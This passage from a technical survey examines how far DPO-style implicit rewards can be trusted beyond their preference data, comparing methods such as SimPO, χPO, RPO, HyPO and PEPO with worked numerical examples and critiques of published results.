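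SimPO removes the problem of the missing reference but introduces another. Under DPO, every reward starts at zero, so a non-zero reward at least shows that training changed something. Under SimPO, a stock phrase can have a high reward before the model has seen any preference labels, because the phrase is common. The reward mixes what the model learned from raters with what it learned from ordinary text, so models with the same pre-training may produce similar margins for reasons unrelated to the preference data.

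We can still compute the log-ratio between a SimPO model and its starting model, and by the lemma the trained model is optimal for that reward too. But SimPO never fitted this log-ratio to the labels, so there is no reason to read σ of the difference as a prediction about raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* adds that its results for implicit rewards require a bounded ratio, which the SimPO objective does not guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe SimPO's reward as a heuristic that does not derive from any KL-penalised objective. SimPO still works well as a training method, with a length-corrected win rate of 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2 in their comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, against 25.1% for DPO.

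### When the better response stays less likely

Even perfect training can leave the better response less likely than its rival, and Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF then stop being equivalent. Write δ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective satisfies

δ_optimum = δ_ref + (true margin) / β.

Their condition is that δ_optimum be positive, which requires δ_ref to exceed −(true margin)/β. With β at 0.1 and a true margin of 1, δ_ref must exceed −10. If the reference model has a δ of −12, the optimum has a δ of −2. Training has then raised the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000, but the model still writes the rejected response 7.4 times as often as the chosen one.

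According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the condition holds for every pair. But the step in DPO's derivation that replaces the reward with a log-ratio is an identity that doesn't depend on the sign of δ_optimum. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the inversion from policy to reward assumes nothing about the reward, so it also holds for the true one. In the example, DPO's implied preference at the optimum is σ(0.1 · (−2 + 12)) = σ(1), or 73%, which equals the share of raters who prefer the chosen response when the true margin is 1.

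The table compares the optimal δ for this reference model with the optimal δ for another, whose δ of −5 satisfies the condition. The policy is again a free table.

| Training | δ_ref = −12 (condition violated) | δ_ref = −5 (condition met) |
|---|---|---|
| KL-penalised optimum for the true reward | −2 | 5 |
| DPO, with 73% of many labels for the chosen response | −2 | 5 |
| DPO, with one label | infinity | infinity |

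DPO matches the optimum in both columns when the labels reflect the raters' true preferences, and in neither column when there is only one label. The methods differ here because of the number of labels. The comparison is also uneven, because RLHF uses the true reward while DPO has to learn from a single label. An explicit reward model fitted to that label without regularisation would also have an infinite margin.

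The proof by Yang and colleagues changes its assumption about labels halfway through. It treats labels as probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model to show that the condition is sufficient, but assumes one fixed label per pair to show that it is necessary. The second part then shifts some probability from the rejected response to the chosen one. Suppose this raises δ by 2 and the implied preference from 73% to 77%. If every label favours the chosen response, the loss on the pair falls from 0.313 to 0.263, so the RLHF optimum can't be the DPO optimum. If 73% of the labels favour it, the loss rises from 0.582 to 0.586. Neither calculation involves δ_ref, so this step doesn't use the violated condition. The "if and only if" therefore doesn't hold under either assumption about the labels.

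Their argument about training dynamics is more persuasive. As DPO raises δ from a very low starting point, the margin grows and the weight on each further update shrinks, possibly before the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one. With a δ_ref of −12, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.23 when the two responses are equally likely, which is still large enough for training to continue. With a δ_ref of −46.7, as large as the standard deviation in their data, it falls to 0.009. Pairs that the reference model misranks this badly could well stay misranked.

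To test the effect of a poor reference model, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. This raised the share of pairs that violate the condition to between 53% and 60%. They then trained on the remaining pairs with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which requires a larger margin when the reference model gives the responses a low probability. Length-corrected win rates were 15% to 17% for DPO and 24% to 28% for CPO. The experiment had no RLHF arm, so it can't show that DPO and RLHF diverge, and Yang and colleagues say that RLHF would also favour the rejected response in such cases.

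A further comparison suggests that the condition is not the main reason for CPO's advantage. The researchers removed the violation directly by replacing every negative δ_ref in the DPO loss with zero, so that a positive margin always requires the chosen response to be more likely than the rejected one. With the undamaged reference model, this modified DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO.

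## Which measurements can show that an implicit reward lacks support?

If a margin has support only when all models that fit the labels agree on it, an obvious test is to train several models and compare them. Suppose a developer runs DPO four times on the same dataset and gets these margins (the figures are invented):

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
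| Training pair | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| Unseen pair | 1.8 | −0.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.48 |

Run 1 alone does not show the lack of support, because its implied preferences are 89% for the training pair and 86% for the unseen one. Across all four runs, the implied preference stays between 87% and 90% for the training pair but ranges from 40% to 95% for the unseen pair, so the data does not determine the unseen pair's margin.

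A small spread is harder to interpret, because it may only reflect the runs' shared starting point. Bootstrapping makes the runs differ more. In one version, each run gives every preference pair a random weight from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so any given pair has zero weight in about 37% of the runs. A margin that depends on one label will then vary a lot between runs.

### Margins, not single rewards

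The comparison has to use margins because the labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards for a prompt. Suppose one run gives responses A and B rewards of 0.5 and −0.2, and another gives them −1.5 and −2.2. The standard deviation of A's reward is 1.41, but the margin between A and B is 0.7 in both runs. The runs differ only in how much probability training moved from A and B to other responses. To compare more than two responses, a developer can subtract from each reward that run's average over a fixed set of responses to the same prompt.

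Explicit reward models have the same problem. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, notes that arbitrary constants can inflate the standard deviation, and trains its explicit ensembles with an added loss term that keeps rewards centred on zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten explicit reward models on the same data and found that they scored the same responses differently. The models also disagreed about the difference in score between the accepted and rejected responses, which arbitrary constants cannot fully explain.

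### Runs that agree and are wrong

Suppose all four runs have learned to reward length. On an unseen pair with a long wrong answer and a short correct one, they might favour the wrong answer by 1.5, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5. The standard deviation is 0.08, lower than for the training pair. Bootstrapping would not help, because nearly every resample contains the same tendency to favour length.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an ensemble of five explicit reward models agreed closely on a high score for a bad answer. When asked which herbs cure cancer, one of the paper's trained policies wrote a list that included Aperol and "Lampshade". The ensemble scored this answer 3.13, with a spread of 0.27. It scored the human-preferred response, which warned against treating cancer with herbs, only 0.65, with a similar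 spread of 0.25.

Reruns on the same data also use the same mix of comparisons. In the three-response example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO would raise the probability of the best response instead of lowering it if the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons. An ensemble can therefore reveal more if its members train on different mixes of comparisons than if they differ only in their random seeds.

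### Does disagreement predict error?

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) tested whether the spread of implicit rewards across an ensemble of policies predicts how wrong those rewards are. The policies, sixteen by default, share one network and differ in small adapters on the output layer and in their Poisson weights. Training uses numerical scores instead of preference pairs. The policies generate candidates, an automatic scorer scores each one, and each policy is trained so that the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between the scores.

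The test used three molecular-design tasks. A language model with 47 million parameters wrote molecules as strings of characters, and the scorer combined predicted binding to a target with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. For each molecule, the test compared the variance of the ensemble's implicit rewards with the squared error of their mean, after removing the constant. The correlation was 0.47 for the target GSK3β, 0.50 for JNK3 and 0.47 for DRD2.

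These correlations are close to the highest that a perfectly calibrated ensemble could reach. If each error is a random draw from a normal distribution with the predicted variance v, the correlation is

√( Var(v) / [3 · Var(v) + 2 · (mean of v)²] ),

which can't exceed 1/√3, or 0.577, because a single squared error is a noisy measure of a variance. But multiplying all the variances by the same factor leaves a correlation unchanged. An ensemble whose variances were a hundred times too small would get the same result. The experiment therefore shows that the ensemble can tell more reliable rewards from less reliable ones, which is weaker than the calibration that Menet and colleagues infer from it.

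The result shows that implicit rewards can carry information about their own reliability, but it is limited evidence about DPO on open-ended text. The policies in POETS received scores for their own candidates throughout training, so the test molecules probably resembled ones that the system had already scored. A DPO model trained on a fixed dataset gets no such feedback on its new outputs. An essay has no scorer that defines the true reward, so the error is much harder to measure. Menet and colleagues report the correlation only for molecules, although one of their other tasks involved writing an answer for a list of frequently asked questions. They also acknowledge that sharing one network may make the uncertainty estimates worse than those of separate models.

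*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studied five models, trained with different seeds, that predict how an environment responds to actions. Disagreement between the models had a correlation of 0.68 with their errors when the actions came from policies for the task, but 0.03 when the actions were random. These models don't predict preferences, but if DPO ensembles behave similarly, disagreement would stop being informative on unfamiliar responses, where developers need it most.

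### Explicit and implicit rewards compared

*RewardUQ* makes the closest comparison between explicit and implicit rewards. Three of its four methods are for explicit reward models: twenty small scoring networks on top of a frozen language model, eight adapters that change the whole language model, and a Bayesian linear layer, which computes a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. The fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, applies to DPO's implicit reward. It trains one policy and recomputes the reward twenty times, each time switching off a random part of the final hidden representation.

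Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. The paper calls a ranking of two responses confident if their intervals don't overlap, and its main score favours methods whose correct rankings are confident and whose wrong rankings are not. The models, which started from Qwen3 models or from reward models built on them, were trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench.

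The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but the small scoring networks did better on UltraFeedback. When the starting point was an ordinary language model, the adapters and the DPO method did better than the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Those two methods improved considerably when the starting model had already been trained to predict rewards. An explicit reward therefore does not guarantee a better uncertainty estimate.

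The paper's intervals for DPO may be affected by the problem with constants, because DPO's loss has no centring term. The paper measures the spread of each response's reward separately and then combines the two intervals. In the example with A and B, the runs agree exactly on a margin of 0.7, but the paper's interval of two standard deviations around each reward would allow margins from about −5 to 6.4. Computing the spread of the margin directly would avoid this.

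The calibration results are good for all four methods, but they don't show that the intervals are useful. The error measure for the intervals counts only cases in which the observed preference rate falls outside them, so a method that always gave an interval of 0% to 100% would have no error. The test pairs are also ordinary responses, and their distance from the training data was not measured.

### Estimating uncertainty from the policy alone

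Houliston and colleagues used uncertainty estimates to weaken DPO's updates on doubtful pairs. Their best method shrinks a response's reward by a factor that depends on its uncertainty. When they trained GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on Anthropic-HH, its responses scored an average of 0.099 with this method and −0.001 with ordinary DPO. The five explicit reward models that had scored the cancer answer provided both the uncertainty estimates and the final scores, so an error that the five models share could raise both.

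An appendix proposes a version with no reward model, which would use the uncertainty of the implicit reward itself. The practical suggestion is to estimate it by predictive entropy,

H(x) = −average of log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy.

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Houliston and colleagues reason that high entropy indicates varied preferences among the responses, provided the policy started from a well-trained reference model.

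They did not test this version. *RewardUQ* has since tested uncertainty estimates for implicit rewards, but it used dropout instead of entropy and did not use the estimates in training. Neither *RewardUQ* nor *POETS* tests the entropy penalty.

There are good reasons to doubt that it would detect missing support. Entropy is a single number for each prompt, so it can't identify which of two responses has less evidence behind it. A request for a baby's name has many good answers and high entropy however many labels there are. Entropy can also fall just as a policy moves away from its data. In the earlier example with three responses, the solution that put 90% of the probability on the unseen response has an entropy of 0.33, compared with 1.05 for the reference model. By this measure, the policy has become much more certain. (The formula for the penalty in the appendix also lacks the minus sign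 in the definition of entropy. Taken literally, it would penalise the most predictable prompts.)

### Prediction sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction uses held-out labels to turn a model's scores into sets of possible outcomes that contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply it to DPO in *LatentCP-DPO*. They train a pilot policy on part of the labelled data and reserve another part for calibration. Each calibration label gets a score of −log p, where p is the label's probability under the pilot's implicit rewards, so less probable labels score higher. The prediction set for a new pair contains every outcome that scores no higher than a threshold. With 1,500 calibration labels and a permitted miss rate γ of 20%, the threshold is the 1,201st smallest calibration score.

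Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which corresponds to a probability of 0.41. If the pilot's margin for a new pair is 0.2, the two outcomes have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the set contains both. If the margin is 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the set contains only the favoured outcome.

For a single pair of responses, the set therefore depends only on the size of the pilot's margin. Any margin above 0.38 gives a one-outcome set, whether a hundred labels support that margin or none do, so the sets detect extrapolation poorly even when the guarantee holds.

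The guarantee requires the calibration pairs and the new pair to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from a single source. The set then contains the actual label with a probability of at least 80%, averaged over pairs. A hit rate of 90% on four fifths of the pairs and 40% on the rest would satisfy this.

Liu and colleagues also derive a range for the true reward difference, which nobody observes. They keep every difference that would give the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − γ/α, where α is the permitted miss rate for the range. If the set contains one outcome, the range for the margin in its favour is

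true margin ≥ log [(α − γ)/γ].

At α = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the true margin is at least 1.61. The experiments on rankings used the same α with γ = 0.20, which lowers the limit to −0.69, so the range would not show which response is better. The bound also relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If the model's preference probabilities are wrong by five percentage points on average, the permitted miss rate at γ = 0.05 doubles from 30% to 60%.

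Neither guarantee extends to responses from a new distribution. Suppose a newly trained policy writes responses on which the pilot has margins above 0.38 but ranks no better than chance. Every prediction set would contain one outcome, and half of the sets would be wrong, although the guarantee allows at most 20%. A developer could recalibrate by having people label a sample of the new responses, but the developer had hoped to avoid collecting human judgements on those responses.

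The method trains the final policy cautiously. At α = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the best implied preference is 83% for a pair with one outcome in its prediction set and 50% for a pair with both. Liu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses from Nectar. Its prediction sets were on average 2.8% smaller than ordinary DPO's, and its accuracy on pairs was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for DPO. The calibration and test prompts came from the same dataset, so this comparison doesn't test the method under a change of distribution.

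Their theory contains a quantity that reflects support, the "comparison coefficient". It is large when small errors on the compared pairs can coexist with large errors on the responses that the best policy would write. But a developer can't compute it, because its definition includes the true reward, and the theorem on the quality of the trained policy assumes that it is finite.

### Distance from the training data

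A distance measure compares a response directly with the training examples. The Bayesian layer in *RewardUQ* provides a version suited to preferences. If d is the difference between the hidden representations of two responses, the uncertainty of their margin is

u = √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), with H = λI + Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ, summed over the training pairs,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The uncertainty is small in directions in which many training pairs differ. Suppose the representations have two coordinates, λ is 1, and the responses in each of 100 training pairs differ by 1 in the first coordinate only. A new pair that differs by 1 in the first coordinate has an uncertainty of 0.10. A pair that differs by 1 in the second has an uncertainty of 1, however large its margin.

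This measure is sensible for explicit rewards, but representations that capture meaning can make it misleading for implicit ones. In the yes-and-no experiment, a distance based on meaning would probably have classed the rewards of the reworded responses as well supported, even though they were reversed. A better version for DPO would replace d with the gradient of the margin with respect to the model's parameters, because those gradients determine how a training step on one pair affects another. A model with billions of parameters would require a rough approximation of H.

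*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far responses written by DPO policies were from training data and how much an ensemble of explicit reward models disagreed about them. It represented each response by its average hidden state in an explicit reward model and computed the distance to the average of a sample of UltraFeedback training examples. Policies trained with a larger β wrote responses closer to that average, but the ensemble disagreed more about them. Both trends held for every increase in β tested.

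The paper suggests that the responses became less diverse and concentrated in a region where the reward models disagree. The distance measure may also be too crude. If the training examples form two separate clusters, their average lies between them and may be far from every example. Measuring distance to the nearest examples would avoid this problem. In either case, the experiment tests the support of an explicit reward, so it does not show how far DPO's own reward can be trusted on the same responses.

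Distance and disagreement may work best together. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, a score that gave equal weight to disagreement and distance from the training data ranked errors better overall than disagreement alone.

### Tracing a margin back to preference pairs

Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. For DPO, removing training pair i would change the margin m of another pair by approximately

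−gᵢ · ∇m · H⁻¹ · ∇mᵢ,

where gᵢ is the probability that the trained model gives to the wrong ordering of pair i, and H is now the curvature of the total training loss. Apart from its sign, this is the first-order formula for a training step, with H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate.

An influence estimate could show whether a margin depends on many training pairs or only a few. Suppose an unseen pair has a margin of 1.5, and a developer retrains the model without the ten training pairs that contributed most to it. If the margin falls only to 1.4, it has many sources, but a fall to −0.2 means it depended on those ten labels. The developer can then read the ten pairs to check whether they are relevant to the response. In the yes-and-no experiment, this method could show whether rejected responses that begin with "My" caused the reversal.

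DPO makes the calculation less reliable. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but the loss on a pair with a single label is minimised only at an infinite margin. As the margin grows, the pair's contribution to the curvature shrinks towards zero, and H⁻¹ can become very large. The usual remedy is to add a constant to H, but the estimates then depend partly on that constant. Retraining without the influential pairs is a more reliable check, but it takes a lot of compute.

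*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applied these methods to explicit reward models, not DPO. It found that they can detect complex labelling biases and help non-expert labellers judge more like experts. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) used DPO to study which pairs are valuable for training. It criticises earlier selection methods for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when a pair's usefulness also depends on the model and the training objective. Support depends on them too, since a pair may constrain the implicit reward of an unseen response in one network but not in another.

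### What DPO changes inside the model

Internal analyses could show whether an unseen response owes its reward to something specific or to a general shift in the model. *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates the effect of DPO as the addition of one fixed vector to the hidden representation,

h after DPO ≈ h before DPO + a · d,

where d is now a direction common to all prompts and a is the size of the shift. The approximation starts from a single choice between two next tokens, for which the direction is the difference between the tokens' rows in the output matrix. The paper cautions that different token pairs have different directions, so the formula for one choice does not imply a direction common to all. For longer responses, the formula is exact only at the point where the two responses first diverge.

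If the approximation were good, the shift would change rewards everywhere, even on prompts unlike any in the data. A developer could estimate d from the training prompts and check how much of the margin on an unseen prompt it explains. A large share would suggest that the margin reflects a general tendency, such as a preference for polite phrasing, rather than evidence about that prompt. The tendency might still be a good guide to what raters want.

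There is some evidence that DPO can change a model's behaviour without removing the capabilities behind it. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by Lee and colleagues, who found that DPO can make a model less toxic by bypassing capabilities from pre-training. A low probability for toxic text on the tested prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model will avoid toxic text on prompts where the bypass might fail.

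Activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model or input to another, can test which internal changes cause a behaviour. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses this kind of patching to look for the layers responsible for preference tuning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier causal studies do not comprehensively cover the standard alignment methods and model families. To test whether an implicit reward has support, researchers would have to patch the same components on training pairs and on unseen pairs. Even if the same components produced the reward margins on both sets, the preference labels might justify only the margins on the training pairs.

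## Can the training method limit extrapolation?

Unsupported rewards are hard to detect after training, so several research groups have tried to limit them during training. Some methods add evidence about responses outside the preference data, either from a separate reward model or from new labels. Others only discourage the policy from moving towards such responses, without assessing their quality.

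### How well the data covers a policy

The theory behind these methods needs a measure of how much a dataset says about a given policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the preference pairs, and define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses = Σ π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x).

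Suppose the reference model writes response A with probability 0.9 and response B with probability 0.1. A policy that always writes A has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a policy that always writes B has a coefficient of 1/0.1, or 10. The reference model has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible.

The coefficient limits how much larger a reward's error can be on the policy's responses than on the data. If a reward is exact for A but wrong by 1 for B, its mean squared error on the data is only 0.1, but it is wrong by 1 on every response from a policy that always writes B. In general, the average error on a policy's responses is at most √(C(π) · ε), where ε is the mean squared error on the data. Here the limit is √(10 · 0.1) = 1, which equals the actual error. More labels reduce ε, but a policy with a coefficient of 10 needs about ten times as many labels as one with a coefficient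 of 1 to get the same limit. If B had a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the coefficient would be 10⁴⁰, and no dataset would be large enough.

### One good policy or every policy

The best guarantee for a fixed dataset is that the trained policy will be nearly as good as any policy the data covers well. The number of labels required depends only on the coverage coefficient of that one comparison policy. A weaker guarantee requires the data to cover every policy that training might return. If response A is better than response B, a method with the first guarantee needs good data only on A, while a method with the second also needs good data on B, because it might otherwise overrate B and return a policy that produces it.

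DPO has only the second kind. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a reference model that writes y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are equally good, each has a reference probability of 0.5, and β is 0.1. Training gives both an implicit reward of −0.01 instead of 0. The labels can't reveal this error because the difference between the two rewards is correct. But this reward means each probability has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.45, and the remaining 0.095 has to go to y₃. At β = 0.01, the same error would move 63% of the probability to y₃.

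In the proof, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is then infinite, because the reference model gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. A real language model never gives a response zero probability. If the reference probability of y₃ were 10⁻⁴⁰, the divergence would be about 8.5 and the KL penalty 0.85, a large but finite loss for a reward error of 0.01.

Song and colleagues also prove that covering every policy is enough for DPO to work. This result is of little use for text, because the coefficient can be enormous. There are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible responses of twenty tokens, so at least one has a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴ or less, and a policy that always wrote it would have a coefficient of at least 10⁹⁴.

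The two-stage route needs less data coverage than DPO. If developers clip the explicit reward to between −R and R, the resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can't exceed 2R/β, and the data only has to cover policies within that distance. This limit still allows individual responses to become far more likely. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β at 0.1, the optimal policy can make a response up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference policy. The advantage over DPO depends on the clipping, because an explicit reward without a limit would fail on the same example, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

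One remedy, HyPO, adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each training step, the policy generates unlabelled responses, which HyPO uses to estimate and reduce the policy's divergence from the reference model. With Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO had a KL divergence of 49, compared with 69 for DPO, and a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. HyPO still did worse on the summaries than published results for PPO.

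HyPO uses the unlabelled responses to measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model, but they contain no information about which responses are good. In the earlier example, where raters compared only y₁ and y₂, a small HyPO penalty would select the solution closest to the reference model, even though that solution makes the unseen y₃ more likely.

### A penalty that grows with the probability ratio

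χPO (χ is the Greek letter chi), the method of Huang and colleagues, penalises the coverage coefficient itself. The policy should maximise

average of r(x, y) − (β/2) · C(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The derivation then follows that of DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). At the optimum, the reward is

r(x, y) = β (z + log z) + a constant for the prompt,

where DPO would have only β log z. The constant cancels as it does in DPO, so χPO can use the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. It also clips the margin to a fixed range. The KL term has to stay because, without it, the optimum can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the formula for the reward no longer holds there.

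The added z has a large effect on responses that become more likely, but little effect on those that become less likely, because log z dominates when z is small. For β = 0.1, the table shows how much more likely a response becomes when its reward exceeds that of a response whose probability has not changed.

| Lead in reward | Increase under DPO | Increase under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |
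| 0.5 | 148 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 22,000 times | 8.8 times |
| 2 | 485 million times | 18 times |

The KL divergence is too weak a penalty because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that always writes a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 has a KL divergence of 9.2 but a coverage coefficient of 10,000. The reward's possible error on such a policy grows with the square root of the coefficient, here by a factor of 100, which is faster than the KL divergence grows. A penalty proportional to the coefficient grows faster than the possible error. With this penalty, if ε² is the mean squared error on the data, the policy can gain at most about ε²/(2β) by exploiting errors, however far it moves from the reference.

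The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's average true reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √( C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Here n is the number of preference pairs, R is the largest possible true reward, |Π| is the number of policies the language model can represent, and V is an upper limit on the implicit margins. This is the better kind of guarantee because it depends only on the coefficient of π*. It assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the language model can represent the optimal policy, and that β is set to suit C(π*). If the developer doesn't know C(π*), the bound grows with C(π*) instead of its square root.

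The theorem relies on the limit V more than it seems to. Changing the loss does not remove the null space described earlier. In a free table, a policy that gives a probability of 0.9 to an unseen response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ can fit the labels as well under χPO as under DPO. But its implicit reward for that response would be around 10³⁹, so the theorem excludes it by assumption. The clipping in the loss acts only on the training pairs, so it can't enforce the limit elsewhere. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that enforcing the limit across all responses may be impractical, because it would require checking every pair of probabilities.

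### What caution costs

Huang and colleagues give an example of what χPO does when the data can't settle a question. A prompt has four possible responses. Half the time, the reference model writes a decent one with a true reward of 0.5. It writes two rare ones with a probability of 0.005 each, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The rest of the time, it writes a poor one with a reward of 0. The model being trained can represent only two reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of the two rare responses.

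With 100 preference pairs, there is a 13% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. Both reward functions then fit equally well, and training may return either. At β = 0.1, the two functions give these policies:

| | Probability of the decent response | Probability of the favoured rare response | Average true reward if training picked the wrong function | Average true reward if it picked the right one |
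|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

DPO favours a response that appears in no comparison. A larger β makes DPO more conservative, but even at the best β, about 0.22, its average reward after the wrong choice is only 0.42. χPO stays close to the decent response in both cases.

If a fair coin broke the tie, though, DPO would average 0.50 and χPO 0.48. χPO has no more information about the rare responses than DPO does. It removes the chance of a large gain along with the risk of a large loss, which is sensible when a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good.

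In the experiments, Pythia-1B learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO and DPO show no clear difference at the usual setting, in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates settings that ruin DPO, although it too got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. Large ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues changed the method for the experiments. They tuned the link function, and in five of the six settings they replaced z with its fourth root. The fourth root penalises large ratios less than the theorem's version does, and tuning the link function gave χPO parameters to adjust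 that DPO didn't have.

### Is a supervised term enough?

Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss to DPO is simpler, and developers already do it to stop the probability of chosen responses from falling. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that this term is a form of pessimism. They start from a contest between a policy and a reward. The reward tries to make the policy look bad compared with some baseline policy, but pays for fitting the labels poorly. The policy then maximises its result against the worst such reward:

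max over π, min over r, of η · [ average of r over π − average of r over the baseline − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + the loss of r on the labels,

where the constant η sets the strength of the pessimism. A policy gains nothing here from an unseen response that only some well-fitting rewards rate highly, because its opponent can choose a different reward.

Liu and colleagues then swap the order of the two steps. For a fixed reward, the best policy π_r is the one from the DPO derivation, and the expression in square brackets reduces to −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over the baseline's responses. Minimising this is the same as fine-tuning the policy on those responses. The full problem therefore becomes minimising the DPO loss plus a supervised loss with weight ηβ. They call this method RPO and, in practice, use the chosen responses as the baseline.

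For a single label that prefers y₁ to y₂, DPO allows the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), which produces the unseen y₃ half the time, while RPO returns (1, 0, 0). RPO's supervised term therefore removes the null space in this case, but it does so by treating y₃ as bad, and it would exclude y₃ even if y₃ were the best response.

Liu and colleagues prove the better kind of guarantee for the original contest. Huang and colleagues don't dispute that proof but show that the guarantee can fail for the supervised version. Swapping the two steps requires a convex set of reward functions, meaning that if the model can represent two rewards, it can also represent every weighted average of them. The four-response example doesn't meet this condition. When the data lacks both rare responses, the two reward functions have the same loss on the labels and the same added supervised loss, so training may still return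 the policy that writes the worthless response 60% of the time.

If the model could also represent the average of the two functions, the supervised term would select it. Both rare responses would then have a reward of 0.5, and the policy would write the decent response 97% of the time. The dispute is therefore about whether a language model can represent something close to the average. A network of fixed size can't in general reproduce the average of two networks of that size, so the proof doesn't apply to real models. But a set of only two reward functions is an extreme case, and a large network may approximate the average closely enough for the supervised term to help.

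RPO's experimental gains over DPO are modest. In a comparison based on the Zephyr-7B chat model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO. With a model based on Gemma, the rates were 15.5% and 15.4%. Liu and colleagues also report that RPO scored 49.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 45.3% for DPO.

### Responses on which an ensemble agrees

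Both χPO and RPO need to know what distribution the training responses came from, or at least a policy that this distribution covers well. Many datasets mix the output of several models, some of them proprietary, and nobody can compute those models' probabilities. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three responses. The best one makes up 93% of the data, but the reference model writes it only once in 4,000 tries. A policy that always writes it has a coverage coefficient of 1.1 relative to the data and 4,000 relative to the reference model. χPO uses the coefficient of 4,000, so it treats the best response as too uncertain and picks a worse one.

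Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using small adapters on a shared model. To generate text, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, after a correction for each policy's overall reward level, and rescales. With three policies and no correction, the result might look like this:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Lowest | After rescaling |
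|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Response B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Response C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Only policy 2 favours C, and the combined policy rarely writes it. An average of the three policies would write C 22% of the time.

Each policy also trains on a more cautious loss. In the theoretical version, a response that won k of n comparisons counts as if it had won k of n + 2, so one win in one comparison becomes a win rate of 33%, and 100 wins in 100 comparisons becomes 98%. Ordinary DPO would give both an infinite target. In the large experiments, the strength of this correction was a tuned constant that made little difference.

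PEPO's theorem gives the better kind of guarantee without knowledge of the data distribution, but only for a free table. Its bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for text. The theorem also requires an impractical number of policies. For one prompt with 20 responses and a 5% risk of failure, it requires 32 policies, although a simulation of that size by Barla and colleagues worked best with three.

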